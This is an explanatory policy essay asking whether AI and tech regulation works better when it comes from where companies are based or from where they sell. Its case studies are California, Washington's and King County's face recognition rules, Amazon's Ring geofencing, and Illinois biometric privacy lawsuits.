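# Does regulating AI where developers are based change their behaviour more than rules elsewhere?

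## The claim, and the ways a rule can reach a company

A government can regulate an AI company because the company is based in its territory or because the company sells there. A home jurisdiction is a place where a company has its headquarters, incorporation or main development staff. A market jurisdiction is a place whose rules reach the company because it offers its product there. The two often differ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, Microsoft and Amazon have theirs in Washington State, and all six sell across the United States and in many other countries. A company's home can also be split across jurisdictions. For example, a company may have its offices in San Francisco, be incorporated in Delaware and train its models in a data centre in Nevada.

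Legislators and campaigners often say that an AI rule affects companies more when it comes from the place where they have their headquarters. If so, a campaigner with a limited budget should start in Sacramento, California's capital, and a small state that hosts a large developer has more power than its population suggests. Otherwise, the location of the companies' customers matters instead, and a rule from any large enough market will work as well. California is the usual example, but it cannot show which view is right on its own because it is both the American industry's main home and the largest state market, with about 14.5% of US economic output.

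### Who makes the claim

The most explicit treatment is Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The California effect is the spread of California's rules beyond the state. It can happen de facto, when companies sell one California-compliant product everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions, or de jure, when other governments copy the rule. Josephson estimates the odds of de facto spread for three types of AI rule.

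The estimate is about 80% for data privacy rules that require safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Developers cannot tell which of the billions of sentences in a training set came from Californians, so they cannot remove them. The data also enters so early that making a second model without it would mean starting again. The estimate drops to about 20% for rules triggered by the amount of computation used in training. Josephson found almost no public demand for such rules in 2022, and thought a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training, while it was still under the threshold, and sell that copy in California. The estimate is again about 80% for a third type, modelled on the European Union's approach of stricter duties for riskier uses.

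These are one author's judgements, reached by scoring each type of rule against five factors. One input is now out of date. California's governor vetoed a bill on very large training runs in 2024, then signed a narrower law on the most advanced models in 2025. The argument about the saved copy still holds, though a developer would have to sell Californians a weaker model.

All three figures concern California as a market. Josephson treats its role as the industry's home separately and gives no odds for it. The paper argues that Californian regulation would matter even if it did not spread, because it would send a powerful signal. Josephson compares it, as he first did in an online forum, to West Virginia suddenly limiting coal production or Iowa regulating new corn technology. A state does not lightly restrict the industry it lives on, so others should take notice when it does. Josephson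 concedes that the comparison is flawed, since coal and corn weigh more in those states' economies than AI does in California's. The comparison is also narrower than it seems, because the signal would go to other governments, and West Virginia's law might well impress Congress without changing anything at a mine in Wyoming.

Other writers do not separate the two roles. *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes the state's promise to its "dual role as an AI hotspot and a powerful economy". It counts 32 of the top 50 AI companies on a *Forbes* list as Californian and includes Microsoft among the state's leading developers, although Microsoft's headquarters are near Seattle. *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together* (2025), an advocate's piece in Tech Policy Press, emphasises that the bills passed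 in "Silicon Valley's home state".

Opponents of regulation make the same claim as a complaint. The libertarian magazine Reason writes of a "Sacramento Effect" that squeezes companies between California and Europe. The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* holds that all US technology companies are in practice subject to California's laws unless Congress overrides (preempts) them. That is an argument about customers, since a Texas company's address cannot bring it under California's laws.

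### What a home government can do

If location matters in its own right, it has to work through something, and there are four candidates.

Courts are the most obvious way a rule can reach a company. A company's home courts can hear almost any case against it. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a company is "at home" where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. In nearly every other place, a claim must arise from what the company did there. The distinction matters mainly for conduct that involves no customer, such as an unsafe training run or a concealed test result, because selling a product in a state already gives its courts jurisdiction over complaints about that product. Whether a company has assets within reach matters more between countries than between American states, whose courts enforce one another's money judgments.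 A foreign regulator may fine a company that has no office or bank account in its territory and never collect.

A state can also reach a company through its staff. Employment law generally follows the place of work, so a state can protect an engineer there who reports a danger to officials, even before the model has any users. Market rules don't give officials information that early. The protection lasts only while the staff work in that state, and Josephson thinks remote work and the large companies' many offices make moving them fairly easy.

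Corporate and charity law reach further into a company. In the United States, state corporate law decides most questions of internal governance, such as the role of directors and how they share authority with managers and shareholders (Pritchard 2009, *London as Delaware?*). Delaware law therefore shapes how a company incorporated there makes decisions, even if all its employees and customers are elsewhere. Where a charity controls the company, as at OpenAI, a state attorney general can also police the use of the charity's assets. This power affects who makes decisions and for whose benefit, but it seldom affects the product directly.

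Political closeness is the hardest to assess because it can strengthen or weaken a government's influence over companies. Officials near the industry know it better and can call in its executives, but they also depend on its jobs and taxes. Governor Gavin Newsom's message vetoing the 2024 bill cited the AI industry's importance to California, according to *California Sets National AI Policy*, an account by the law firm Metaverse Law. A home government may therefore pass weaker rules than a distant one would. Companies can also lobby governments elsewhere. Brookings credits San Francisco-based OpenAI, as well as the French company Mistral, with winning changes to the EU's AI Act.

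### Bradford's five conditions

Political scientists such as Daniel Drezner have taken a rival view, treating market size as the best guide to a government's influence over companies abroad, wherever they are based. The law professor Bradford (2012) refined that view in *The Brussels Effect* to explain why so many companies follow European rules outside Europe, a pattern now called the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter statement of the theory, sets out five conditions. Market size is one of them but is not enough on its own.

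**Market power.** A company's response depends on the size of the regulated market relative to its other markets, weighed against the cost of adjusting. Bradford's example is a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Korean and Japanese makers, which had strong European sales, adapted to it, while American makers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, hardly responded. None of these companies was based in Europe, so the difference in sales is a likelier explanation than location.

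**Regulatory capacity.** A government needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them, above all by shutting them out of the market. Josephson adds that a large enough fine can serve the same purpose. He cites the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

**A preference for strict rules.** Only the strictest rule spreads, because a company that meets it usually meets the looser ones too. Until the 1980s the United States set the world's norms for consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them. Europe then became the stricter regulator, and American firms began adjusting to its rules.

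A regulation must have **inelastic targets**, meaning that the thing regulated cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of the products they buy, but capital can move, a shipping company can register its vessels under another flag, and a corporation can choose where to incorporate.

**Non-divisibility.** Making a separate version for one place must be harder or more expensive than making a single version for all. The reason can be legal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone. It can be technical, as when Google could not be certain which of its users counted as European and so adjusted its data practices worldwide. It can also be financial, as when Apple put USB-C charging ports in iPhones everywhere after the EU required them.

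In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue that non-divisibility in AI depends on when in development a rule requires a change. A rule that forces an early change makes the developer split the system early and maintain two versions from then on, which is expensive. If the developer can comply at the end, with a filter or a label, both versions can share the expensive part of development. They expected European rules to spread for some AI products and not for others, a forecast that can now be checked against later experience.

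None of the five conditions refers to where the producer has its headquarters. If anything, the condition about inelastic targets counts against the home claim, since headquarters, charters and laboratories are easier to move than customers.

### The first California effect was about cars

The name comes from political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995), and its leading case is exhaust emissions. In 1970 Congress let California set stricter limits for cars than the rest of the country. In 1990 it tightened the national limits to California's level, let California set stricter ones again, and gave other states the choice between the two standards. By 1994 twelve eastern states had asked to adopt California's newest rules.

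The carmakers that California regulated had their headquarters mostly in Michigan, Japan and Germany. California had no power over their charters or head offices and little over their engineers. Its influence came from having drivers who wanted cars. The case that gave the California effect its name was therefore a market effect, and it does not support the idea that regulating an industry at home works better.

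Car makers' later history also shows that a foreign market can influence the home government. In the 1980s German manufacturers already built cars to American standards for export, so stricter European limits would cost them little and some of their European rivals a good deal. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) recount in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* that this strengthened the German government's push for such limits. In a statistical analysis, they also found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

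The effect has limits. Fredriksson and Millimet's *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002) looked beyond cars to each state's overall pollution control costs between 1977 and 1994, and found at best a minor role for California. That fits Bradford's conditions, since much of that spending goes on factories, which don't cross state lines as cars do. The introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of ten essays that grew out of Vogel's book, likewise reports a move towards stricter standards but continued differences between countries.

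### Rules on sales and rules on location

Whether a company can escape a rule by moving depends on whether the legislature applied the rule to anyone who sells a product in the state or to anyone who develops it there.

A car emission limit covers every car sold in the state that sets it. Car makers therefore gain nothing by leaving a country that tightens its standards, according to the ICCT (2017), a transport policy research organisation. California's consumer privacy law also covers companies that do business in the state, whether or not they are incorporated there, and Brookings judges that this makes the law hard to evade.

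By contrast, Josephson expects companies to easily avoid a rule on models built in California. The locations of data centres support this. When the paper was written, Google listed none in California but had two in neighbouring Nevada and one in Oregon, and Meta had none in California either. To prevent avoidance, Josephson proposes applying the rule to every model that enters California, wherever it was trained.

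Basing a rule on sales carries its own legal risk. US courts read the Constitution as limiting how much a state may burden trade with other states, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. Brookings notes that critics had accused the privacy law of violating this doctrine, and that AI's economic importance might prompt someone to challenge a far-reaching California AI law on the same grounds.

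### Five responses and what they cost

A company that faces a new rule can comply everywhere, or it can geofence, which means switching a product off or changing it only for users in one place. It can also leave the market, move its operations, or fight the rule through lobbying and lawsuits. Manufacturers faced this kind of choice under Proposition 65, a 1986 California ballot measure that requires warnings on products containing chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. They could abandon the state, label only the goods bound for it, or label everything. Josephson suggests that adding one labelling machine to the line was often cheaper than predicting which boxes would end up in California, and the warnings also appear on products sold in other states.

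The same comparison works for AI. The figures that follow are invented, and they treat a company as simply choosing the cheapest option.

Suppose a photo app has a feature that earns $100 million a year, $4 million of it in a state that bans the feature. Dropping the feature everywhere would lose the full $100 million. Geofencing, which turns it off only in that state, would cost $5 million a year, made up of the lost $4 million and $1 million to run the geofence. Leaving the state would lose the $4 million and the company's other revenue there. The company geofences, and users in the other 49 states see no change. It would do better to change the feature everywhere only if a fix acceptable to the state cost less than $5 million a year across the whole business. These figures are the same whether or not the company has its headquarters in the regulating state.

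Now suppose a state regulates how developers train their models. A company could follow the rule everywhere for $10 million a year, train a separate model for the rest of the world for $500 million, or leave the state's market and lose $60 million a year in business. It would comply everywhere because that is cheapest. Even if the separate model lasted ten years, it would cost $50 million a year, five times as much as complying.

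What a rule attaches to affects whether a company gains by moving. Suppose the company can shift its development to another state for a single payment of $30 million. If the rule attaches to sales, the company still has to comply after moving, so the move saves it nothing. If the rule attaches to where the company builds the model, moving ends the obligation and saves $10 million a year, which covers the cost of the move in three years.

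| Response (invented figures, total cost in $ million) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Train a separate model | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Leave the market | 60 | 180 | 300 |
| Move, when the rule attaches to sales | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Move, when the rule attaches to place of development | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A real company would also face problems that the table omits, such as researchers who refuse to relocate and the risk that the new state passes the same law a year later.

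A company can fight the rule while also responding in any of the other ways, and fighting is often cheap. In the training example, five years of compliance cost $50 million, so a $4 million campaign is worth paying for if it raises the chance of defeating the bill by more than eight percentage points. Where the company is based may well matter here, because a local employer can point to the jobs it provides and may make an exit threat, a statement that it will move or invest elsewhere if the rule passes.

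Where a company is based also affects how it can respond to a rule. It can escape a rule in a market where it only sells by stopping sales there. If its home state regulates development, stopping sales does not help, because its laboratory is still in the state. It has to comply, move or fight the rule. A home rule on development is therefore stronger than a market rule against a company that cannot easily relocate, and weaker against one that can.

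### What evidence would separate the two

If a company changes its behaviour after its home state passes a law, that is weak evidence that location matters, particularly in California, where the company would also be protecting its sales. A better test compares how the company changes one product in response to a home rule and to a similarly strict rule elsewhere. If it changes the product everywhere for its home state but only geofences it for a similar-sized market elsewhere, location has some effect. A competitor based elsewhere that sells the same kind of product in the home state provides another check. If the competitor responds in the same way, the market is the likelier cause.

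Timing also matters when deciding whether a rule caused a change. A company that withdrew a feature in March did not do so because of a bill first thought of in June, and the real cause may be a lawsuit or newspaper investigation in February. Companies also act ahead of laws they expect, so the date of the first serious draft can matter more than the date of signing. Rules may also affect where a company is based. The ICCT thinks it is no coincidence that Tesla developed in California, which had required car makers to sell zero-emission vehicles since 1990.

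Research on cars shows that a careful design can measure how a policy in one country affects products sold in another. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) studies a subsidy of roughly $700 to $1,500 that Japan introduced in 2009 for buyers of fuel-efficient cars. It compares the models Japanese makers sold in both the United States and Japan with those they sold in the United States but not Japan. The two groups' fuel economy followed similar trends from 2003 to 2009. After that, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65% relative to the others, about a third of the 25.2% improvement they made in Japan itself. The effect was larger for models whose production was concentrated in one place, as non-divisibility predicts.

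Both groups came from the same manufacturers, so any effect the subsidy had on a company as a whole, through its politics or its staff, would tend to cancel out. The remaining difference depends on whether a model was on sale in Japan, which looks like a market effect.

The comparison between manufacturers is harder to interpret. American makers' cars showed no significant change, but those makers sold very few cars in Japan. For the large Japanese makers, Japan was both home and, in most cases, the source of 15 to 20% of their worldwide sales. Separating the effect of being based in Japan from the effect of selling there would have required a foreign maker with a large share of the Japanese market, or a Japanese maker that sold almost nothing at home. For AI, the nearest equivalents are companies that face strict rules in a home state too small to matter as a market, and companies that face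 them in a large market where they have no offices.

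## Seattle-area biometric rules and Amazon's face recognition

Amazon and Microsoft, two large sellers of face recognition software, both have their headquarters in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The state is only a modest market for them, with about 8 million people, a little over 2% of the US population. This makes it a useful place to look for a home effect. If rules affect a company more when they come from its home, Amazon should treat Washington's rules at least as seriously as similar rules in other places of that size.

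### A ban on the county's own use

On 1 June 2021 the King County Council voted 9-0 to stop county departments from using face recognition. The council says the county, which has 2.3 million people in and around Seattle, was the first in the United States to pass such a ban.

Commentators thought the location mattered. In *King County, Wash., Bans Government Facial Recognition*, a post for the policy group Center for Democracy and Technology, Li called the ban "especially notable" because both companies have their headquarters in the county. Brian Hofer runs Secure Justice, a Californian group that opposes overreach by governments and companies. He told the trade publication Smart Cities Dive that "symbolism does have real value" and that the companies marketing the technology now knew from the vote that a significant part of the local community did not want anyone to use it.

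The ordinance bars the county's administrative offices and executive agencies, including the Sheriff's Office, from using face recognition or information derived from it, and from contracting for someone else to use it on their behalf. Li describes two exceptions. Departments may use evidence that came from face recognition if they neither generated nor requested it, and they may use the technology to comply with a federal law on searches for missing children. The ordinance does not bind cities inside the county, so Seattle's police follow the city's 2018 rule, which requires the City Council to approve any face recognition system first.

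The ordinance also gives individuals a private right of action. Security Sales & Integration's *Government Use of Facial Recognition Banned in King County (Wash.)* (2021) explains that they can sue the county if they find out that it used face recognition to identify them. The clause does not allow suits against Amazon or Microsoft, and the ordinance does not restrict private or commercial use. A shop in the county could still install face recognition, and Amazon could go on developing it there.

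Os Keyes, a face recognition expert at the University of Washington, praised the ordinance but told the technology news site GeekWire that it was "fairly innocuous". In practice, Keyes expected it to stop the county from building a network of face-recognising cameras and its investigators from emailing photographs to other police forces to run through their systems. Officers from at least a dozen Washington police departments had made such requests through an informal mailing list.

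King County's ban limits the county's police, but its only effect on the companies was the loss of one possible customer. The Sheriff's Office said that no county agency was using the technology when the council voted, so the ban cancelled no existing contract. The idea also came from outside the county. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen cities had followed by the time King County voted. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, had promoted many of these bans with similar wording.

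### The companies had already stopped selling to police

On 10 June 2020, almost a year before the county's vote, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis and face recognition service. The only reason Amazon gave in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* was that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and a year might give it time to do so. Amazon continued to supply organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims.

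Amazon faced pressure from more sources than that statement suggests. Police in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, two weeks earlier, and protests had spread across the country. Researchers had found that face recognition made more errors on women and people of colour, and Fortune (2020) reported that activists feared police would use it to target Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and Amazon's own employees had already urged the company to stop selling Rekognition to government agencies, according to Courthouse News (2020). IBM and Microsoft announced similar decisions in the same week. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to police until there was a national law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*).

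Neither company cited a Washington State rule as its reason. Both pointed to Congress, where Democrats had proposed a police reform bill that would have restricted federal officers' use of face recognition and banned it on body-worn cameras. The closest thing to a local influence was the employees' campaign, since many of Amazon's office staff work around Seattle, but that pressure came from inside the company and didn't depend on a law.

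Amazon made its pause indefinite in May 2021, about two weeks before the King County vote, when the council was already considering the ordinance. The coming vote is unlikely to have prompted the decision, because the pause applied to police across the United States, while the ordinance covered one county whose agencies did not use the product. The original one-year pause was also about to expire, so Amazon had to decide that month whether to extend it, regardless of what the council did.

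Amazon attached no end date to the 2021 extension. Microsoft's condition, a national law, remains unmet. In late 2025 Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature* reported that Congress had passed none of the recent bills to limit face recognition. Microsoft tightened its position in 2024 by barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service, which gives access to OpenAI's models, for face recognition.

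The scope of Amazon's pause has always been unclear. Courthouse News reported that Amazon did not answer questions in 2020 about whether the pause covered federal agencies. In early 2024, the US Justice Department's inventory of its AI systems listed an FBI project, then in its first phase, to use Rekognition on images and video. The pause therefore restricts some police uses of one service but did not end Amazon's face recognition business.

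### Washington's laws on biometric data

State law can reach companies in a way the county's ordinance does not. Washington has three relevant laws, and the wording of the two that apply to private companies shows why they have put so little pressure on Amazon.

Washington's 2017 biometric law requires a company to give notice, obtain consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use before it enters someone's biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or an iris pattern, in a database for a commercial purpose. The law excludes photographs, video and data generated from them, and it does not count a security purpose as commercial. A company that takes face measurements from a doorbell's video could argue that it falls outside the law on both grounds. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group,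 Washington has never done so.

The second law, signed in March 2020, governs how state and local agencies use face recognition. According to Li, its main requirements are accountability reports, public hearings and, in some circumstances, a warrant. Agencies must also buy only from suppliers that let outsiders test the software for accuracy and unfair differences between groups of people.

Microsoft helped shape this law. It had campaigned for such rules since 2018, and the bill's main sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company as a programme manager. When the governor signed the bill, Smith welcomed it as a breakthrough. The ACLU's Washington branch had wanted a moratorium on government use instead.

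The 2020 law shows how being close to lawmakers can benefit a local company. Microsoft had an interest in a law that permitted police use under conditions, since a moratorium would have closed the police market. The law cannot explain the sales pauses ten weeks later, because it let police keep buying face recognition, applied in only one state, and imposed no duties until July 2021.

The third law, the My Health My Data Act, is the one with real force against companies. Democrats passed it in 2023 without Republican support (Goldstein-Street, 2025, *Lawsuit against Amazon provides first test of WA’s health data privacy law*). The act counts biometric data as health data, including face images from which software can extract a template. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the person has requested, and someone delivering a parcel has not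 requested face recognition from a doorbell camera.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, like California's consumer privacy law, covers companies that do business in the state, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). The firm adds that any Washington resident can sue, as can anyone else whose health data a company collects there.

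Amazon was the first company sued under the act's private right of action. On 10 February 2025 a Washington resident filed a proposed class action in Seattle's federal court, alleging that Amazon's advertising software, which other companies build into their phone apps, harvested location and other data without consent. The suit sought to enforce a law of Amazon's home state, but the plaintiff could have brought the same claim against a Californian advertising company whose software ran on the same phone.

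Other states' versions of the act omit its most threatening clause, which lets individuals sue. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) lists similar laws in Connecticut and Nevada and a New York bill then awaiting the governor's signature.

The right to sue is also weaker in Washington than in Illinois. People in Washington sue under the state's general consumer protection statute, which requires them to prove an injury to their business or property and normally awards what they lost. A court can triple the award, up to $25,000. The Illinois biometric privacy law instead provides for statutory damages, which a company owes without proof of financial loss. According to a Washington State presentation (2023), these are up to $1,000 for each negligent violation and up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

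Suppose a company scans the faces of 100,000 people without their consent, and each can bring one claim. In Illinois, the company would owe $100 million, at $1,000 per claim, while in Washington it would owe only the losses those people could prove the scan had caused, which for most might be nothing.

### Where Ring switches face recognition off

Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In December 2025 it launched Familiar Faces, an optional feature for customers in the United States and Canada. When a person approaches the camera, software turns their face into a faceprint, a numerical description it can compare with others. Camera owners can save and name up to 50 people, and they get an alert such as "Chris at Front Door" when the software recognises one of them.

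The software raises a legal problem because it has to scan a face before it can tell whether the face is familiar. It therefore creates faceprints of people who never consented, such as neighbours, postal workers and children selling cookies. In its reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey, Amazon (2025) left customers to get any consent required. The app reminds them that they may need it, and it deletes the data for unnamed faces after 30 days.

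Ring's support page *Familiar Faces* lists Illinois, Texas, Portland in Oregon, and Quebec as places where the face recognition feature is unavailable "due to specific legislation". The list does not include Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters, or California, where Ring has its main place of business.

EFF asked Amazon whether the feature would be available in Washington State and in the roughly 16 states that require opt-in consent for sensitive data. In its written reply, which EFF published, Amazon did not mention any of these states. It said that it expected customers to use its products lawfully and that an in-app message would remind them about consent.

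Amazon launched the same product in all these places within a few months, so differences between them should explain where it held back. The table below compares the four exclusions with Washington and two other states whose laws EFF considers strict on this point. Colorado requires a company that helps decide how biometric data is used to get consent, and Maryland essentially forbids collecting it from bystanders.

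| Place | Population (millions, rounded) | Who can enforce the rules on private companies | Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 31 | Attorney general, who has won settlements above $1 billion | Unavailable |
| Illinois | 13 | Individuals, for fixed sums | Unavailable |
| Quebec | 9 | Privacy regulator, with fines tied to worldwide revenue | Unavailable |
| Washington | 8 | Individuals, for proven losses, and the attorney general | Available |
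| Maryland | 6 | State officials | Available |
| Colorado | 6 | State officials | Available |
| Portland, Oregon | 0.6 | Individuals, for fixed sums | Unavailable |

Market size does not explain the pattern, because Ring gave up a city of about 600,000 people and kept a state of 8 million. Where Amazon is based does not explain it either, at least not in the direction campaigners expect. Ring treated Amazon's home state the same as Maryland and Colorado, which have consent rules but no comparable record of enforcing them against companies like Amazon.

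Companies face a credible prospect of a large bill in all the excluded places. EFF describes them as the places with the most active enforcement of biometric privacy, and cites the sums that Google and Meta have paid over similar features in Texas and Illinois. Quebec fits too, since a company there must obtain express consent and notify the regulator before it starts a biometric database.

Portland passed two bans on face recognition in September 2020, one on its own agencies and one on private companies, which was the first of its kind in the country. The private ban took effect in January 2021 and forbids private entities to use face recognition in "places of public accommodation", which means shops, hotels, restaurants and other places that serve the public. People may still use it to unlock their own phones. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 for each day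 of the violation, whichever is greater.

The definition of public accommodation excludes private residences, so Portland's ban doesn't seem to cover a doorbell on a family house. It does cover small businesses, some of which also have Ring cameras outside. Amazon turned the feature off for the whole city anyway. Across the river in Vancouver, Washington, the same doorbell can recognise faces, although the wording of the 2023 act seems to require a passer-by's consent. An outright ban with a fixed sum owed for each day of violation deterred Amazon more than a consent rule under which each claimant must prove a loss.

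Ring geofenced its face recognition feature, turning it off in places with strict rules, as the theory in the previous section would predict. A doorbell stays at one address and the processing happens on Amazon's servers, so the company can switch the feature off for one city without building a second camera. The rules in Illinois and Texas therefore protected people there but changed nothing for anyone else. If Washington had passed the Illinois law, Amazon would probably have excluded Washington too.

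None of Amazon's home jurisdictions in this comparison has a strict, well-enforced rule on private face recognition, so the comparison cannot rule out that such a law would have had an unusual effect on the company. It does show that being at home did not make Amazon more careful about a law that carried a smaller threat.

The message Hofer saw in the King County vote did not keep face recognition away from front doors in the county either. Four and a half years later, residents could turn on Amazon's version with their phones. The council had voted only on government use, so Amazon was not defying it, but a symbolic vote gave the company no reason to treat the area differently.

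### Suing Amazon in its home court

Someone who believes in the home effect could reply that the comparison leaves out the courts. Washington's legislature may have done little to restrain Amazon, but people from all over the country can sue the company in Seattle, and a judge there could order it to change its behaviour.

On 1 June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in Seattle's federal court. He said that Ring cameras had captured his face when he visited friends and family, and sought to represent everyone in the United States whose face Ring's face recognition had processed. Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) bases the choice of court on Amazon's headquarters and Ring's terms of service, which select Washington's courts and law.

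The claims rest on Virginia law. They include breaches of its consumer protection and computer crime statutes, the use of a person's likeness for trade without written consent, intrusion on privacy, negligence and unjust enrichment. Sigwalt's lawyers brought no claim under Washington's 2017 law or its 2023 act. They argued that Amazon's geofencing showed Ring could follow biometric privacy laws everywhere, because it already did so in Texas, Illinois and Portland. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature as privacy fight moves to federal court* noted the same argument. If a judge accepts it, a strict rule in one state could help plaintiffs in another, wherever the company has its offices.

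The plaintiffs amended the complaint within about a week (MLex, *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring*, 2026). The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon* and is before Judge Kymberly Evanson. Amazon and Ring had asked her to dismiss it by 22 September 2026. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that plaintiffs cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorised (Kimery, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, 2026). Hagens Berman, a Seattle law firm representing the plaintiffs, lists the case as active.

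Suing a company where it is based does have a procedural advantage. A Virginian whose face a camera scanned in Virginia could probably sue there, but bringing a nationwide class action there is harder. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017) lets a company object when people with no connection to a state bring claims there over events that happened elsewhere. Courts disagree about how far that applies to class actions, and filing where the company is based avoids the dispute. Virginia residents took the same route in June 2026, when they sued Google in federal court in California, where it is based, over face detection by its Nest cameras, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*.

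A court in a developer's home state can apply another state's law, however, and the Seattle court has often done so in biometric cases. Miller Shah's *Alarm Bells Ring* describes how a Seattle judge refused in August 2022 to dismiss a case in which Michelle Wise accused Ring of collecting faceprints in breach of the Illinois statute. *BIPA suits move forward against Amazon, Clearview AI*, a note from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that another Illinois claim against Amazon survived in the same court. Both cases depended on Illinois law, so they would have continued even if Washington had repealed all its own biometric laws.

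Amazon and Microsoft were also sued in Seattle under the Illinois biometric law, over a set of face images they had obtained from IBM. IAPP's *Amazon, Microsoft seeks BIPA suit dismissals* (2021) reports their argument that their conduct in Illinois did not break that law. In October 2022 the judge ruled for both companies because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. Although their home court had full jurisdiction over them, it could not apply another state's law to what they had done elsewhere.

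A company's contracts can extend its home state's law to customers in other states. In October 2025 Judge Evanson dismissed California claims against Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, because the customers had enough notice that Washington law would govern disputes. Bloomberg Law's *Audible Defeats Proposed Class Action Over Meta Pixel Tracking* (2025) reports that the case had started in California. A strong Washington statute could therefore protect Amazon's customers in other states. That would be an advantage for a home legislature, but it depends on the company choosing Washington law in its terms, which it can change. Ring, a Californian business, also uses a Washington clause. The clause is least useful in a face recognition case, because people who walk past a camera have not accepted anyone's terms.

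The 2023 act may have one more home effect. It protects anyone whose data a company collects in Washington, and it defines collecting broadly enough to include processing. If Ring processed a Virginian's faceprint on a computer in Washington, that person might have a claim under Washington law without visiting the state. The location of Amazon's servers would then matter more than the location of its headquarters, and it could respond by moving the processing to a data centre elsewhere.

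The Ring plaintiffs' case depends heavily on the second argument in the motion to dismiss, that general consumer and privacy laws do not cover faceprints. If the judge accepts it, people from states without a biometric statute will have gained little by suing in Seattle. If the judge rejects it and the plaintiffs eventually win the order they want, Amazon may have to change Familiar Faces across the country, which Washington's legislators have not achieved. The change would come from a court in Amazon's home city applying other states' laws.

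## Illinois biometric lawsuits against companies based elsewhere

No large consumer technology company has its headquarters in Illinois, yet four have paid a total of $877 million to settle claims under the state's biometric privacy law. Illinois has under 4% of the US population. It is a bigger market than Washington State but still small enough for a company to switch off a feature there, as Ring does with face recognition.

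### Consent first, or a fixed sum

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008 with fingerprints mostly in mind. The act opens with the finding that national corporations had picked Chicago as a test site for finger-scan payments in grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. It adds that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company that ran such payments, had just gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know who would end up with their prints.

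The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, the hand or the geometry of the face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get their informed written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. It needs consent to pass the data on, with a few exceptions such as a warrant, and it may not sell or profit from the data even with consent. The act exempts government agencies, their contractors while working for them, and many financial institutions.

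The act's private right of action lets individuals sue. A person who wins can recover $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees, and the court can order the company to stop. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case about a teenager's thumbprint at an amusement park, that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. A lawyer can therefore bring a valuable case for thousands of people who have lost no money.

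### One violation per person or one per scan

The original act set damages for each violation but did not specify whether scanning the same finger every day counted as one violation or many. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the Ohio burger chain White Castle, that every scan counted separately. White Castle had estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 workers. The company and its supporters had warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

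Much depends on how violations are counted. A hypothetical employer has 100 workers who clock in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year, and it never asked for their written consent. The time limit for suing is five years, so each worker can sue over 2,500 scans.

| How violations are counted | Violations | Owed if negligent | Owed if reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 250,000 | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
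| Every person | 100 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Illinois amended its biometric privacy law on 2 August 2024 so that repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, as does repeated disclosure to the same recipient. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, applied the amendment to cases already under way when it passed (Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA* (2026)). Illinois state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, so the Illinois Supreme Court could still decide otherwise.

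The amendment helped employers far more than it helped companies with millions of users. A photo service that scans five million people in Illinois without their consent still faces at least $5 billion in damages, because the law sets a minimum of $1,000 per person.

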